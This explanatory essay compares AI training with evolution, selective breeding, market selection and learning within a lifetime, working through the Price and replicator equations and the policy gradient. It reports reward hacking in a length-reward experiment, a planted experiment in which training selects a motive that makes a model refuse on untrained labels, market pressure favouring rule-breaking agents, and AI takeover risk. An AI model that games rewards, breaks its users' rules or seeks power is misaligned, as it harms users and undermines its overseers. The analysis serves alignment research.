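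In a third experiment, Bailey gave the coins real effects. When the coins were "vitamins" that added energy and fertility, the coin coefficient rose to its maximum of 1, and all 12 populations survived. The coefficient for food fell from 0.3 to 0.13 with strong vitamins and to 0.04 with weak ones. When the coins were poison, all 12 populations died out if the poison was strong and its supply rose quickly, but 9 of 12 survived a weaker poison whose supply rose slowly. In the last experiment, Bailey introduced coins to Ents that had never seen any and whose coin coefficient was 0.001. They ignored useless coins but learned to seek out vitamins, and the coefficient for vitamins reached its maximum after about 15,000 seconds.

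The Ents could only reweight seven things their designer had listed, but their wants still came to match whatever had recently helped them reproduce, as long as the world changed slowly enough. Human surroundings have lately changed within a few generations, which gives evolved wants little time to adapt.

### How open a training environment can be

A training environment for a coding agent typically consists of a copy of some software, a description of a fault, the tools the agent may use, and the tests that decide its reward. Developers vary all of these, because an agent that practises on one problem may learn to solve only that one. Robotics researchers also vary friction, weight and lighting in a simulator, so that the policy will still work on a real robot. Such variation exposes the agent to many situations, but only to kinds that somebody thought to include.

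In self-play, an agent's opponents improve as it does, which makes its environment less predictable. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way in 2017. In a hide-and-seek game OpenAI built in 2019, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away. Finally, the seekers learned to ride boxes across the floor, which the designers hadn't foreseen. This is a form of coevolution, but the physics and the rule for winning stayed the same.

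Other researchers have made the tasks change as well. POET, a system from 2019, evolved obstacle courses alongside the simulated walkers that had to cross them, and kept only new courses that were neither too easy nor too hard. In 2021 DeepMind trained agents on millions of automatically generated games.

Language models can now invent their own training tasks. In Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues released in 2025, a single model writes short programming problems and also solves them, and a computer checks the answers by running the code. If the model solves a problem in a fraction p of its attempts, it gets a reward of 1 − p for writing it. It gets no reward for writing a problem it never solves. A problem it solves a quarter of the time therefore brings a reward of 0.75, and one it always solves brings 0. This favours problems near the limit of the model's ability, and that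 limit moves as the model improves.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, keep the world fixed and evolve the rewards. A language model writes reward functions as short programs, RL trains a new policy on each, and the system scores every policy under every reward. It keeps a reward only if the policy trained on it scores higher under that reward than every other policy and random behaviour. A second language model uses the scores to choose what sort of reward to try next. Across a card game and three simulated control tasks, the final populations of policies were 1.8 times as diverse as those the method produced without this second model.

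Bolouri and colleagues also tested the evolved policies on ten card tasks that played no part in the evolution. After 10,000 practice episodes, a controller that switched among the evolved policies beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes more often than not, though the 10,000 episodes don't include the training that produced the evolved policies. People chose the games, the amount of practice and the rule for survival in this system, but not the individual rewards.

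Papers on language models often use "open-ended" in a different sense, for tasks with no single right answer. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026), a model builds web applications and earns reward for meeting a rubric, a list of requirements that draws on human expertise. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoRS* that a rubric that stays fixed during training becomes unreliable, even if it is comprehensive, and that the same is true of a fixed reward model. One reason is that the scores of the model's answers may become too similar to separate better answers from worse ones. So a chosen environment can stop working as intended even if nothing new enters it.

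Open-endedness has no settled definition. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) requires that the learner can keep acquiring useful information about the environment and keep improving because of it. The paper argues that neither unlimited rewards nor an infinite set of actions is enough. For example, a game that doubles its payout every round, whatever the player does, has unlimited rewards but nothing to learn. An endless supply of new programming problems might meet this standard for a long time, but it would not be an open world, because the agent would never encounter a rival company or an angry customer. Developers know roughly what sorts of things an agent can encounter in training, except in cases where agents have acted outside their test environments.

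### Training as selective breeding

Some critics prefer the comparison with selective breeding mainly because of this control. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* points out that evolution could not relabel a misplaced reward or supply better examples during a human's life. In a more ambitious version of the comparison, careful, friendly people breed other humans for friendliness and obedience. The resulting humans would quite likely be friendly and obedient across the range of situations that people face today, and might remain so well beyond that range.

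Opponents of this comparison cite the tiger's coat. Deer have trouble telling orange from green, so selection for hiding from deer produced an animal that looks bright orange to humans. Selection controlled the coat only as far as the prey could see it, and a developer's tests likewise shape only the traits they detect. Opponents also argue that a breeder starts with a dog, a familiar animal, while a neural network could be strange in ways that nobody thinks to check.

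One answer is that developers can specify billions of examples of the behaviour they want, and gradient descent tends to find simple solutions that fit them. This makes a wildly arbitrary result less likely. It doesn't help if the simplest solution is wrong, so developers still have to know which examples would rule it out.

### Foxes and dogs

The best-known experiment on breeding for behaviour began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to repeat the domestication of the dog with silver foxes. He and Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the project, started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms. Every month, the experimenters offered each cub food while trying to stroke it, and they gave it a final tameness score at about seven months old. They bred only from the tamest, usually at most 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.

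By the sixth generation, some cubs whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters. Trut reported in 1999 that such cubs made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent after 30 to 35 generations. Within 12 generations, stress hormones in the tame foxes' blood fell to a little over half the level in unselected foxes, and they later halved again. The researchers bred a separate line for aggression, and its foxes became fiercer.

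The tame foxes changed in other ways as well. Some had floppy ears, curled tails or white patches. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that cubs from the tame line followed a person's pointing gestures as well as puppies do, although nobody had bred them for this ability. For decades, writers cited these foxes as evidence that selection for one trait brings many others with it.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this part of the story in 2020. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century and had already favoured tame ones. Some of the supposed by-products, such as white patches, had appeared on farms before Belyaev began. Chance can also make a rare trait common in a small breeding population. Trut and her colleagues replied that the Canadian foxes had been far less tame than theirs. Lord and colleagues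 did not deny that Belyaev's selection had changed the foxes' behaviour.

The better-supported result is the encouraging one. Breeders used a simple test to select foxes for a single visible trait and got it within a few decades, and the animals' hormones changed along with their behavior. But the breeders had an easy target, because the test measured almost exactly what they wanted. A fox that licks a stranger's hand is tame. Honesty in an AI is harder to test for, because an AI may give honest-looking answers without being honest.

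Dogs came from a much longer and less orderly process. They are very attentive to people. When a task becomes impossible, pet dogs look to a person for help much sooner than hand-raised wolves do. But breeders have controlled behaviour less precisely than breeds' reputations suggest. Kathleen Morrill and colleagues surveyed the owners of 18,385 dogs and sequenced the DNA of 2,155 of them. They reported in 2022 that breed explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in behaviour between individual dogs.

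Breeders have controlled appearance much more tightly, with some bad side effects. The bulldog's flat face makes it hard to breathe, and a British survey published in 2010 found that 86 per cent of bulldog litters were delivered by caesarean section. Breeders could see these problems but carried on because buyers and show judges liked the look, so being able to watch and correct only helps if whoever is in charge wants to make the correction.

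### Whether it matters that somebody is trying

The philosopher William MacAskill made a more basic objection to the comparison with evolution in his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He wrote that evolution was not trying in any meaningful sense to produce creatures that would maximise their reproduction in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas AI developers will be trying to do the equivalent. They can test an AI in many environments, including ones designed to expose its faults. They can also shape it much more finely than selection among genomes could, inspect parts of its internal workings, and train away any general desire for power.

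One defender of the book answers that MacAskill mistakes the role of the comparison with evolution, which supports only a modest claim about a single training run, that the link between what training rewards and what the learner ends up wanting is complicated and poorly understood. In the defender's account, the book argues separately that some of the resulting faults will be hard to notice and repair. A fault might appear only after an AI has thought for a long time about what it wants, or after it has built other AIs. MacAskill's list mostly describes what developers do around training runs, so it bears on these later claims, and the defender complains that he left out the book's arguments for them. A critic of this defence replies that few readers would find such a narrow claim in the book, and that the book would still need to connect it to how developers train models in practice.

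Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that engineers have many tools that evolution lacked. He doubts these will be enough if companies race to build superintelligence, because he thinks the companies mostly hide symptoms. In his example, researchers painstakingly train a model to stay within limits, and the limits fail as soon as users switch to Portuguese. MacAskill responded that he takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously and had put it at 1 to 10 per cent. He asked how anyone could be confident that all current work will fall short, even with help from AI systems close to human ability.

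MacAskill is right that evolution, which no one directed, is poor evidence of what developers can achieve by deliberately shaping an AI's goals. Their success depends largely on whether they can test the AI in the situations that matter most. They can check how it responds to a harmful request, but checking what it would do with a real chance to seize power is much harder, because the test would have to convince a very capable AI that the chance was real. Belyaev didn't have this problem when he bred foxes for tameness, because the foxes didn't know they were being tested.

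### Selection by the market

Even if developers control each training run, nobody controls the larger process the runs belong to. *One very crucial advantage we have over evolution is that our goals* suggests that evolution should be compared to the whole field of machine-learning research. Companies release different models, and customers keep using some and drop others. Developers build later models with methods and data from earlier ones, and they copy what succeeds, so popular designs have more successors. Lewontin's three conditions therefore hold, at least loosely.

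Since 2023 some AI safety researchers have argued that this process will favour selfish AI, meaning AI that spreads at people's expense, whether or not it intends to. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught. If the second agent earns more, rival companies have to adopt something similar or lose business. Companies also save money by checking agents' work less and delegating more to them, which reduces human influence over the next generation of agents. A careful developer can't prevent this alone, because less careful developers can still release their own models.

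*The Selfish Machine* disputes the conclusion. It argues that selection becomes less like natural selection the more it works through the choices of intelligent people who plan ahead. It compares this to domestication and says people may well choose docile, obedient AIs even in a ruthless market. But it agrees that feral AIs, reproducing and competing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

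Whether customers drop a faulty agent depends largely on whether they can see the fault and whom it harms. They will quickly drop an agent that deletes their files. They may be slower to drop one that flatters them, and some will prefer one that cuts corners in ways that harm strangers. In that last case, restraint is only a disadvantage to the agent, as it was in Brennan and colleagues' sandbox.

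Market selection and training can also push in opposite directions. Suppose two models are equally popular, and one breaks its users' rules in 2 per cent of tasks and the other in 6 per cent, so the average is 4 per cent. If the second model gets more done and its share of use rises to 60 per cent, the average rises to 4.4 per cent. If both developers then halve their models' rates in the next versions, the average falls to 2.2 per cent. Conduct improves even though customers favour the model that breaks more rules, because the developers reduce rule-breaking faster than customers' choices increase it. However, a developer whose more compliant model is losing customers has less reason to make the next correction.

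## How a score changes the learner: selection and gradient updates

When customers drift towards an AI model that breaks more rules while developers correct it, the mix of models changes, and so do the models themselves. George Price, who also helped to devise the Hawk–Dove game, published an equation in 1970 that separates these two kinds of change in any population:

$$\Delta \bar z = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z) + \mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

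Here z is any measurable trait, z̄ is its average over the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one step, such as a generation. The relative fitness w of a type is the factor by which its share of the population grows, so w averages 1. The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if types with more of the trait tend to grow faster. Δz is the difference in z between a type and its successors, and 𝔼 is the average over types, weighted by their shares.

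In the earlier market example, the two models broke rules in 2 and 6 per cent of tasks, and their shares moved from half each to 40 and 60 per cent. This makes w 0.8 and 1.2. The first term, the covariance, is the effect of selection and comes to 0.4 percentage points. The developers' corrections make the second term −2.2 points, so the average rate of rule-breaking falls by 1.8 points. In biology, the second term covers mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

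### The replicator equation

To follow the share of a single type, let z be 1 for that type and 0 for all others. If offspring always match their parents, the second term disappears. In continuous time, the first term then becomes the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = q_i\,(r_i - \bar r), \qquad \bar r = \sum_j q_j r_j$$

The share q_i of type i changes at the rate q_i(r_i − r̄), where r_i is the type's growth rate and r̄ is the average growth rate, weighted by share. A type therefore gains share if it grows faster than average. For example, if a common type has a share of 0.9 and a growth rate of 1, and a rare type has a share of 0.1 and a growth rate of 2, the average is 1.1. The rare type's share then grows at 0.1 × (2 − 1.1) = 0.09 per unit of time.

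### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, θ, rather than the shares of types. A basic way to raise the expected return J(θ) is to move the weights along the policy gradient, which without discounting is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

∇_θ stands for a list of slopes, one for each weight. π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy chooses action a_t in situation s_t. The advantage A_t is the expected return after that action minus the average expected return from that situation. Each update therefore makes better-than-average actions more likely and worse-than-average actions less likely.

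Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, worked out how this rule relates to the replicator equation. The relation is clearest for an agent that makes one choice among a few options. The network assigns each option a number y_i, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

Now q_i is the probability of choosing option i, r_i is its reward, and J is the average reward r̄. The slope of J with respect to the logit y_i is q_i(r_i − r̄). This has the same form as the replicator equation, but it gives the rate of change of a logit rather than a probability. With the same numbers as before, the rare option's logit rises at a rate of 0.09 and the common option's falls at the same rate, so the gap between them changes at 0.18. The rare option's probability then grows at a rate of only 0.1 × 0.9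 × 0.18 ≈ 0.016.

The natural gradient removes this difference. The ordinary gradient is the direction that raises J fastest for a given small change in the logits, while the natural gradient is the direction that raises J fastest for a given small change in the probabilities. To find it, one multiplies the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits. For softmax, its entries are

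$$F_{ij} = q_i(\delta_{ij} - q_j)$$

where δ_ij is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, give a short derivation. Multiplying F by the list of rewards r yields q_i(r_i − r̄) for each option, which is the ordinary gradient. Undoing that multiplication leaves r itself, so each logit rises at a rate equal to its option's reward. (Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. For the same reason, this doesn't affect the result.) The probabilities then change at the rate

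$$\frac{dq_i}{dt} = q_i\Big(\frac{dy_i}{dt} - \sum_j q_j \frac{dy_j}{dt}\Big) = q_i(r_i - \bar r)$$

This is the replicator equation, so for a simple choice among options, following the natural policy gradient is mathematically the same as natural selection among types that breed true.

The ordinary gradient differs most when the better option is rare. The table shows how long an option with a reward of 2 takes to reach a probability of one half when the alternative has a reward of 1. The unit of time depends on the size of the learning steps, so the useful comparison is between times in the same column.

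| Starting probability | Replicator equation | Ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |

Hennes and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a game in which a player wins by matching an opponent's choice of heads or tails. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds and tails for the rest. By then, a softmax learner has nearly stopped playing tails, and is slow to start again because the update for tails is proportional to the probability of playing it, which is now small. A learner that follows a discrete version of the replicator equation recovers much faster.

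These calculations assume that the learner knows the reward of every option, but in practice it usually tries one option at a time. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* that the replicator version then has to divide each update by the probability of the option tried, to correct for how rarely the learner tries it. For an option with a probability of 1 per cent, this makes the update a hundred times as large on the few occasions when the learner tries it. This factor cancels out in the ordinary gradient, so its updates are less erratic.

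### How much the shared mathematics proves

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the correspondence to most learning algorithms. He starts from the Price equation and arrives at

$$\Delta\theta = Mf + b + \xi$$

where θ can be a network's weights or the average traits of a population. The force f is the slope of performance with respect to each trait or weight. The matrix M, which Frank calls the metric, determines how far the learner moves in response to a given slope. The bias b covers other systematic changes, such as the momentum that many training programs carry over from earlier steps, and ξ is random noise.

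Frank says that this law is "not an empirical hypothesis" but a mathematical structure, obtained by dividing change into parts. If the same law also describes Newton's method for finding the top of a curve and the updating of beliefs on new evidence, then the fact that evolution and RL both fit it is no reason to expect them to produce similar minds. It does show that both strengthen whatever correlates with a high score, which is one premise of the argument from evolution.

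The match with the replicator equation is also limited to a fixed list of options, each with its own logit. But in a large network, the same weights affect the answers to millions of questions, so a change that improves one answer alters others.

Some people defend the comparison by its predictions instead. In *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?*, an online discussion, one participant lists parallels between the two. Species often lose structures they no longer use, and networks often lose skills when they train on something else. Antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when there are no antibiotics, and networks that developers have hardened against attacks tend to perform worse overall. A critic replies that anyone can find such parallels afterwards, whereas the brain has actually given engineers ideas for network designs. The critic also argues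 that what is simple for mutation differs from what is simple for gradient descent. This last objection is the most relevant to goals, because it concerns which solutions each process reaches and not just how quickly it reaches them.

### Where new variants come from

In Frank's formula, the two processes differ most clearly in M. For natural selection, M is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population. If all the animals have equally thick fur, selection can't make fur thicker, however useful that would be. Strong selection also uses up variation, so it slows down until mutation supplies more. In plain gradient descent, M is a step size that is the same in every direction, so training can change any weight that affects the score.

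Mutations are random with respect to what an animal needs. Calculating in advance whether a mutation would help would require tracing its effects through the folding of a protein, the growth of a brain and a lifetime of behaviour. Evolution involves no such calculation, so a mutation is tested only when an animal is born with it. In a neural network, by contrast, a procedure called backpropagation calculates the slope for every weight in one pass back through the network.

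But RL also relies on chance, because the agent has to try an action before it can earn a reward for it. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method for language models, the model writes several answers to each question. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the question until its random attempts produce different scores. Similarly, the first term of the Price equation is zero when all types are equally fit.

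A population, like the hawks and doves, can also keep variety that a single network may lose. RL tends to concentrate a policy on whatever has earned the most reward, and the table above shows how slowly a nearly abandoned option can come back. However, developers can return to an earlier copy of the weights, which no species can do with its genes.

### Credit for a result

An agent may take hundreds of actions before it gets a reward. Working out which actions contributed to the result is called credit assignment. Evolution does this crudely. The result of an animal's life is its number of offspring, so if a falling tree kills it early, the loss counts equally against all its genes. Selection still separates useful genes from harmful ones because sexual reproduction puts each gene into many different bodies, and luck averages out across them.

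The advantage A_t in the policy gradient can score each step separately. A chess program that learns to estimate its chance of winning can identify the move that lost the game. With language models, developers often give up this precision. GRPO applies the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer, so a pointless remark in a correct proof gets as much credit as the key step. But pointless remarks also turn up in wrong proofs, so over many answers their credit tends to average out, as it does for genes. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) notes that assigning credit token by token is difficult and may not help.

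This makes language-model RL more like evolution than it appears from the policy gradient formula. It also means that training can reinforce habits that merely accompany success. If a model tends to sound confident when it is right, training on correctness will also reward sounding confident, and only confident wrong answers will weaken that habit.

### Information per generation and per episode

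A population can gain little information from selection in each generation. If half of all offspring die without breeding, selection provides at most 1 bit, the equivalent of one yes-or-no choice. If only one in eight breeds, the limit is 3 bits. In a 2003 textbook on information theory, David MacKay estimated that a population gains roughly 1 bit per generation if its variation comes only from mutation. If parents also recombine their genes, his limit rises to about the square root of the genome's size, which is 10,000 bits for a genome of 100 million bits. The "handful of bits" in Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement is close to MacKay's estimate for mutation alone. Humans also recombine their genes, so they may have gained much more per generation.

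Any single variant accounts for very little of the information gained through selection. Suppose that one of two types starts with a 10 per cent share and leaves twice as many offspring as the other. After one generation its share is 18 per cent. Frank measures such changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two sets of shares. The change in this example is about 0.04 bits, and a complete takeover would be 3.3 bits.

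A pass-or-fail reward also provides at most 1 bit of information per episode, and only if the agent passes half the time. At a pass rate of 10 per cent it provides about 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent about 0.08. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab argue similarly in *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) that the information a model receives when learning to imitate a text grows with the number of tokens, while policy-gradient methods receive a roughly constant amount per episode. They also found that RL worked about as well when training only a very small add-on to a network as when training all the weights.

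In RL, every weight may move, but the reward does little more than determine whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. The network that pretraining produced determines which weights have to move to make that change. The usual contrast between the few bits evolution gains and the billions of weights gradient descent adjusts is therefore misleading for RL. RL's advantage over selection is that it can run many more trials. A training run can include millions of episodes, whereas a million human generations would take about 25 million years.

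### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies are a family of algorithms, dating back to at least the 1970s, that improve a network by trying random variants of it. Researchers can use them to change the update method while keeping the network and the reward the same. Qiu and colleagues used one to fine-tune all the weights of language models, the largest of which had eight billion.

In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model and adds a little random noise to every weight, with different noise in each copy. The copies answer the training questions, always choosing the most probable next token, and each copy gets a reward. The program rescales the rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and then updates the original weights:

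$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

N is the number of copies, ε_n is the noise in copy n, Z_n is its rescaled reward, and α sets the step size. A weight goes up if the copies in which it was higher tended to do better. The sum divided by N is the covariance between reward and noise, so it corresponds to the first term in the Price equation. Unlike animals, the copies leave no descendants. The program discards them and makes new ones by adding fresh noise to the updated network, so the variation never runs out.

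Qiu and colleagues tested the method on a task called Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. They compared it with GRPO and with PPO, another standard RL method. The table shows the percentage of problems that some of the models solved. The GRPO results are from the better of two settings.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
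|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All the methods used the same number of training examples. The smallest model hardly ever solved a problem, so RL had almost no successes to reinforce. Random changes to the weights may have produced copies of the model that did slightly better, and the evolution strategy could learn from those.

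In another experiment, the researchers rewarded a model only for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct answer. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. This is reward hacking, since the reward depended on length alone. Models trained with the evolution strategy earned similar rewards without any such penalty, and the researchers saw no hacking.

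The researchers suggest the reason is what each method averages over. An evolution strategy raises the average reward of a whole neighbourhood of slightly different networks, so a trick that stops working when the weights change a little adds little to that average. RL samples each token at random and can find by chance a single token that exploits the reward. The researchers say they don't yet have direct evidence for this explanation, and the result comes from one model, one very simple reward and four runs per setting. If the explanation is right, an evolution strategy would have no particular protection against learning to flatter users, because flattery probably works just as well after small changes to the weights.

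A later paper, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026), reports that evolution strategies came close to GRPO on mathematics and reasoning tasks, but that models trained with them lost more of their earlier abilities than models trained with GRPO. So it is too early to say that evolution strategies generally do less damage to a model.

### Reaching the score and instilling the goal

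Critics of the comparison with evolution, such as MacAskill, stress that developers can shape an AI much more finely than selection could shape humans. This is a good argument about motives that affect the score, because gradient descent acts directly on the weights that produce behaviour. If a model is rude to customers and the grader penalises rudeness, training can change the weights responsible.

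Precise updates can train a learner on a score's mistakes as effectively as on what the score gets right. *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)* (Mattsson, 2025) applied replicator dynamics to a simple game model of RL from human feedback. Training led to aligned behaviour under ideal conditions, but the same dynamics favoured misaligned behaviour when the human judge's choices were biased.

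Precision also doesn't help with motives that differ only outside training. Barzdukas and colleagues built a small language model to demonstrate this. They first taught it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answers correctly when a question is labeled A and refuses when it is labeled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical. Afterward, the model answered as each character about half the time.

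The researchers then used RL on questions with label A only and rewarded correct answers, whichever name the model gave. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on A rose from 40 to 63 per cent, while its accuracy on B fell from 40 per cent to zero. It still answered the same questions correctly under label A, so it had not lost the ability to answer them. When the researchers trained it on B instead, it came to answer mostly as Bob, and its accuracy on A collapsed.

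In a version with six labels, a model trained on any three refused on the other three. In another version, the labels were years. A model trained on 2025 tasks performed poorly on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not improve its performance on 2027 tasks. This is a problem for developers who hope to correct a model continually as new situations arise.

The researchers planted these characters and don't expect natural failures to look much like this, so the experiments don't measure how often real models contain such conditional motives. They do show that gradient updates can raise a score by selecting among motives already in the model, and that this selection can ruin behaviour the score doesn't measure. A more exact update would have made the same selection, because nothing in the training data counted against Alice, so adding a few questions with label B would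 have helped more.

When two motives earn the same reward, their initial strengths can determine which one dominates after training. Suppose that one motive earns 1 and controls 70 per cent of a model's behaviour, while two others both earn 2 and control 20 and 10 per cent. Under the replicator equation, the two better motives take over and keep their ratio of 2 to 1. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under the ordinary softmax gradient, the ratio instead grows in favour of the one that started stronger. In this example it reaches about 14 to 1 by the time the worst motive controls only 1 per cent. Real networks don't contain a fixed list of motives, each with a single number. But if honesty and a wish to please the grader earn the same reward, the result of RL may depend largely on which was stronger before it began.

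## Genes, reward circuits and learning within a lifetime

Humans are born with some motives stronger than others. Babies like sweetness and dislike pain before they know anything about sugar or injury. But most of what an adult wants, such as a pay rise or a win for the local football team, comes from experience. Human goals therefore come from two-level optimisation, in which evolution, the slow outer process, shapes a brain that learns quickly within a lifetime. The argument from evolution compares AI training with the outer process, but several critics think it should compare training with learning within a lifetime.

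At the outer level, natural selection changes which genes are common. Genes direct the growth of the brain, including its reward circuits, which are groups of cells that respond to particular events, such as sugar on the tongue. Genes also shape the rules by which these responses strengthen or weaken connections between brain cells. At the inner level, the brain learns from experience. When a child tastes ice cream, the sugar activates a reward circuit, and the child comes to want ice cream. Later the child learns to get excited at the sound of the ice cream van, a response that no gene specifies.

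A standard model of this kind of learning updates the value V of a situation s after each step:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. The bracket is the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the learner expected. Suppose a light always comes just before a drop of juice worth 1, and α is 0.1. The light's value is 0.1 after one pairing and about 0.88 after 20, so the light has become rewarding in itself. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found a similar pattern in monkeys' dopamine cells. The cells first responded to the juice, but after training they responded to the signal that came before it, and their firing dropped if the juice did not arrive.

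Unlike a video game, nature doesn't display a score. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, call this the reward paradox. The taste of an apple is only a sensation, so the animal itself has to give it a value. They favour a theory in which the brain tracks how far the body is from a desired state, and reward is the reduction in that distance:

$$r = \lVert \theta^* - \theta \rVert - \lVert \theta^* - \theta' \rVert$$

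θ* is the desired state, θ the current state and θ′ the state after acting. If an animal is 2 units short of food and 4 units short of water, its distance is √20, or about 4.47. One unit of water reduces this by 0.87 and one unit of food by only 0.35, so the animal drinks first. Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also acquire desired states during life, such as financial stability or moral worth. If so, experience changes what counts as a reward, as well as teaching people where to find rewards.

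### What a genome can specify

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities and so holds 2 bits, for a total of 775 megabytes. The brain has about 86 billion neurons and, at roughly 1,000 connections each, 86 trillion connections. Identifying the target of one connection would take about 36 bits, so a complete wiring list would need about 390 terabytes, 500,000 times what the genome can hold.

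This calculation rules out a genome that lists every neural connection, but innate knowledge is still possible. A short rule can generate a complicated pattern, and spiders spin webs without being taught. Adding a single desire might take very little DNA.

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that selection faces a different obstacle, because genes can't easily connect a reward circuit to an idea such as money. Each brain forms that idea from its own experience, in cells whose later role can't be predicted from the genes. Genes can connect a reward circuit to the sweetness receptors because the nerves from the tongue grow to much the same place in every baby. Selection therefore has to work mostly with cues that an untrained brain can detect.

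In newly hatched chicks, genes supply only enough to get learning started. The chicks have a weak innate preference for objects with a head and neck, which makes them approach the nearest hen. They then learn what she looks like and follow her in particular.

Some evolutionary psychologists think this picture gives genes too small a role. They argue that animals have many specialised reward circuits, such as those for feeding, mating and avoiding disease, and that a few simple rewards could not produce such reliable behaviour. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that people learn nearly everything they value from scratch. But even a specialised circuit has to respond to cues, such as signs of a suitable mate, and detecting those cues is not the same as representing fitness.

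### Why selection favours proxy rewards

An animal could not learn much from its fitness even if it could perceive it. *Learning and evolution* points out that evolution gets one number per life, the number of offspring, whereas an individual gets information from its senses all the time. That information is only indirect evidence of how well the animal is doing, but evolution can turn some of it into an internal reward.

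Suppose that one diet leads to 2.1 offspring on average and another to 2.0, with the usual random variation around each average. A standard statistical test would need about 3,200 lives on each diet to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. An animal cannot learn which diet is better from its own reproductive success, because it has only one life and the results come too late for it to change what it eats. Selection can still favour a taste for the better food because it acts across the many lives in a population.

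Economists have studied this problem by asking where preferences come from. In a 2001 paper, Arthur Robson asked why individuals would evolve preferences at all, rather than fixed choices. Fixed choices work well if the same options keep coming up. If the options are often new, individuals do better with a fixed liking for certain outcomes, such as eating, and the ability to learn which options lead to them.

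Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels explained in 2006 why these likings would be for something other than descendants. If people understood perfectly how each action affected their number of descendants, selection would only need to make them want descendants. When their understanding is faulty, a direct liking for food or sex can correct their mistakes. Suppose people believe fatty food does nothing for their reproductive success, when it is worth 0.1 offspring. A liking for fat that is also worth 0.1 makes them choose correctly. But if they later learn the truth and keep the liking, they will value fat at 0.2 and eat too much of it.

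The remaining model, which Luis Rayo and Gary Becker published in 2007, also explains why satisfaction fades. It assumes that happiness, V, has fixed limits, here 0 and 1, and that people can't distinguish two options if their expected happiness differs by less than a small amount. A forager chooses among places to gather food. A place with average harvest μ gives a harvest y that varies with luck, with standard deviation σ. Selection favours the V that best helps the forager tell the best place from slightly worse ones, so expected happiness should rise as steeply as possible with μ. If luck follows a bell curve, the slope is

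$$\frac{d}{d\mu}\,\mathbb{E}[V(y)] = \int V(y)\,\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma^2}\,p(y \mid \mu)\,dy$$

where p is the probability density of each harvest. The fraction is positive for harvests above μ and negative for those below. To make the slope as large as possible near the best place, V should therefore be 1 for every harvest above that place's average and 0 for every harvest below it.

Suppose that harvests can range from 0 to 100, the best place averages 20, harvests at each place vary with a standard deviation (σ) of 2, and a forager notices differences in expected happiness of 0.05 or more. If happiness rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the whole range, the forager could distinguish two places only if their averages differed by at least 5. If happiness instead jumped from 0 to 1 at a harvest of 20, a difference of about 0.25 from the best place's average would be enough.

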